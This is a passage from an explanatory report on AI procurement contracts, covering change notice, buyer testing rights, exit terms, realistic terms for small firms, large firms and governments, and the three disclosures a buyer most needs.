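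#### Changes and test access

Bridge and colleagues propose that the customer be allowed to stay on one version of a model for at least 12 months after its release, and get 90 days' notice before the vendor withdraws it. The vendor would also have to give notice of any change likely to make the service materially worse, and the customer could then keep the old version or cancel the affected part of the contract without penalty. For the claims tool, "change" should include a new scanner, new standing instructions, a lower reasoning setting and sending a larger share of requests to a fallback model.

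An integrator can't keep a model running after its developer retires it, but it can promise to forward the developer's retirement notice immediately. Zava would ask to see that notice and the integrator's plan for moving to a replacement model.

Notice of a change is useful only if the insurer can test the product. The contract should let the insurer run its own files through the live product before accepting it and after every material change, and through both versions side by side before a switch. The contract should also let the insurer keep the results, and it should fix the price of test runs in advance so that the vendor can't discourage testing with high charges.

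#### Leaving

If the tool fails its tests, the insurer needs to be able to leave without losing what it has built. In *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026), Morgan Lewis advises customers to secure rights to their prompts and evaluation datasets, written confirmation that the vendor and its subcontractors have deleted their data, and a firm duty on the vendor to cooperate with its replacement. The evaluation data matters most because, with its test files and the correct answers, the insurer can compare a new vendor with the old one within days.

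The contract also has to specify when bad results allow the insurer to leave. Bridge and colleagues would let the customer cancel and get a refund of prepaid fees if the vendor misses a target in two measurement periods in a row. This works badly with small samples. If the limit is 2% and the insurer checks 100 answers a month, a tool with a true error rate of exactly 2% will exceed the limit in about a third of months, and in both months of any given pair about one time in ten. A fairer rule might require a larger test after a month with three to five errors, and let the insurer leave if that test confirms the problem.

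### What different buyers can obtain

Few buyers will get all these terms. The table gives a realistic aim for each type of buyer.

| | Small firm | Large firm | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | Written answers before purchase | Schedule attached to the contract, with a warranty | Schedule as a condition of bidding |
| Changes | The vendor's usual notice, plus its own monthly check | Fixed version for a year, right to refuse a worse one | Notice, and access to old and new versions together |
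| Tests | A trial on an ordinary subscription | Acceptance test on the live product before full payment | Its own tests throughout the contract |
| Exit | Monthly plan, exportable data | Refund and help with the move | Right to terminate if disclosures are false |

A small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still ask questions by email and keep the replies. It can also test 150 files in a trial month and avoid paying for a year in advance. Walter (2026), a lawyer who advises young companies, warns in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* that these companies often come to depend on an AI provider before they notice. He recommends deciding on a "plan B" before building the tool into the business. Small firms in the same trade could also share the cost of a test, since their files are probably similar.

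A large firm has more room to negotiate, especially with an integrator that wants its business. Its biggest risk is asking for too much. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers that applies just as well to companies, warns that unrealistic accuracy demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. For an off-the-shelf product, it suggests comparing the vendor's standard terms with the buyer's requirements, which would let the firm negotiate only over the gaps that matter.

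Governments can set conditions for every bidder, but even the US federal government had to compromise on GSA's AI clause after companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

City governments have much less power. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often cited intellectual property when refusing to answer questions in a tender or complete a standard fact sheet. In three of the interviews, employees said vendors had refused to break down accuracy by group, such as the demographic groups a system is used on. The vendor of one gunshot detection system provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance once the system was in use, so city staff had to devise their own measures.

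The cities' own purchasing rules caused some of their weakness. Staff could often get cheap or free tools without a tender or a negotiated contract, and a city that joined another government's existing contract usually accepted its terms unchanged. A disclosure schedule that applies only to formal tenders would miss these purchases. Cities also failed to ask vendors about risks. In one chatbot purchase, the city and the vendor never discussed the risk of wrong answers.

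The cities that did best had decided in advance what they would refuse to buy. One IT director cancelled a purchase when the vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", because city policy treated that answer as unacceptable and gave her the authority to say no. Reviewers in other cities raised similar concerns but couldn't stop the purchase. These accounts come from interviews in 2023 and 2024 that covered mostly large cities, so practice may have changed, but a company of any size could adopt the same rule.

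### If only three items are possible

A buyer that can get only three things should ask for what it can't easily find out alone. It can measure error rates, abstention and calibration on its own files if it has access to the tool. But its tests may miss a weakness that the vendor has seen across hundreds of customers, and it may not notice when the vendor changes the model. The three items to keep are therefore:

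1. a list of known weak areas and untested conditions
2. the exact model and configuration, with notice when either changes
3. access to the live product for the buyer's own tests, before signing and after each change.

The first two requests require no new measurements, so a vendor can't cite cost as a reason to refuse them. The third costs the vendor little if the buyer pays for the test runs.

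A buyer with no staff to run tests should replace the third item with the vendor's counts of right, wrong and withheld answers for each type of document. It can use those counts to estimate the rates for its own mix of files, but it has to trust the vendor's definition of a right answer, as hospitals did when they bought Epic's first sepsis model.
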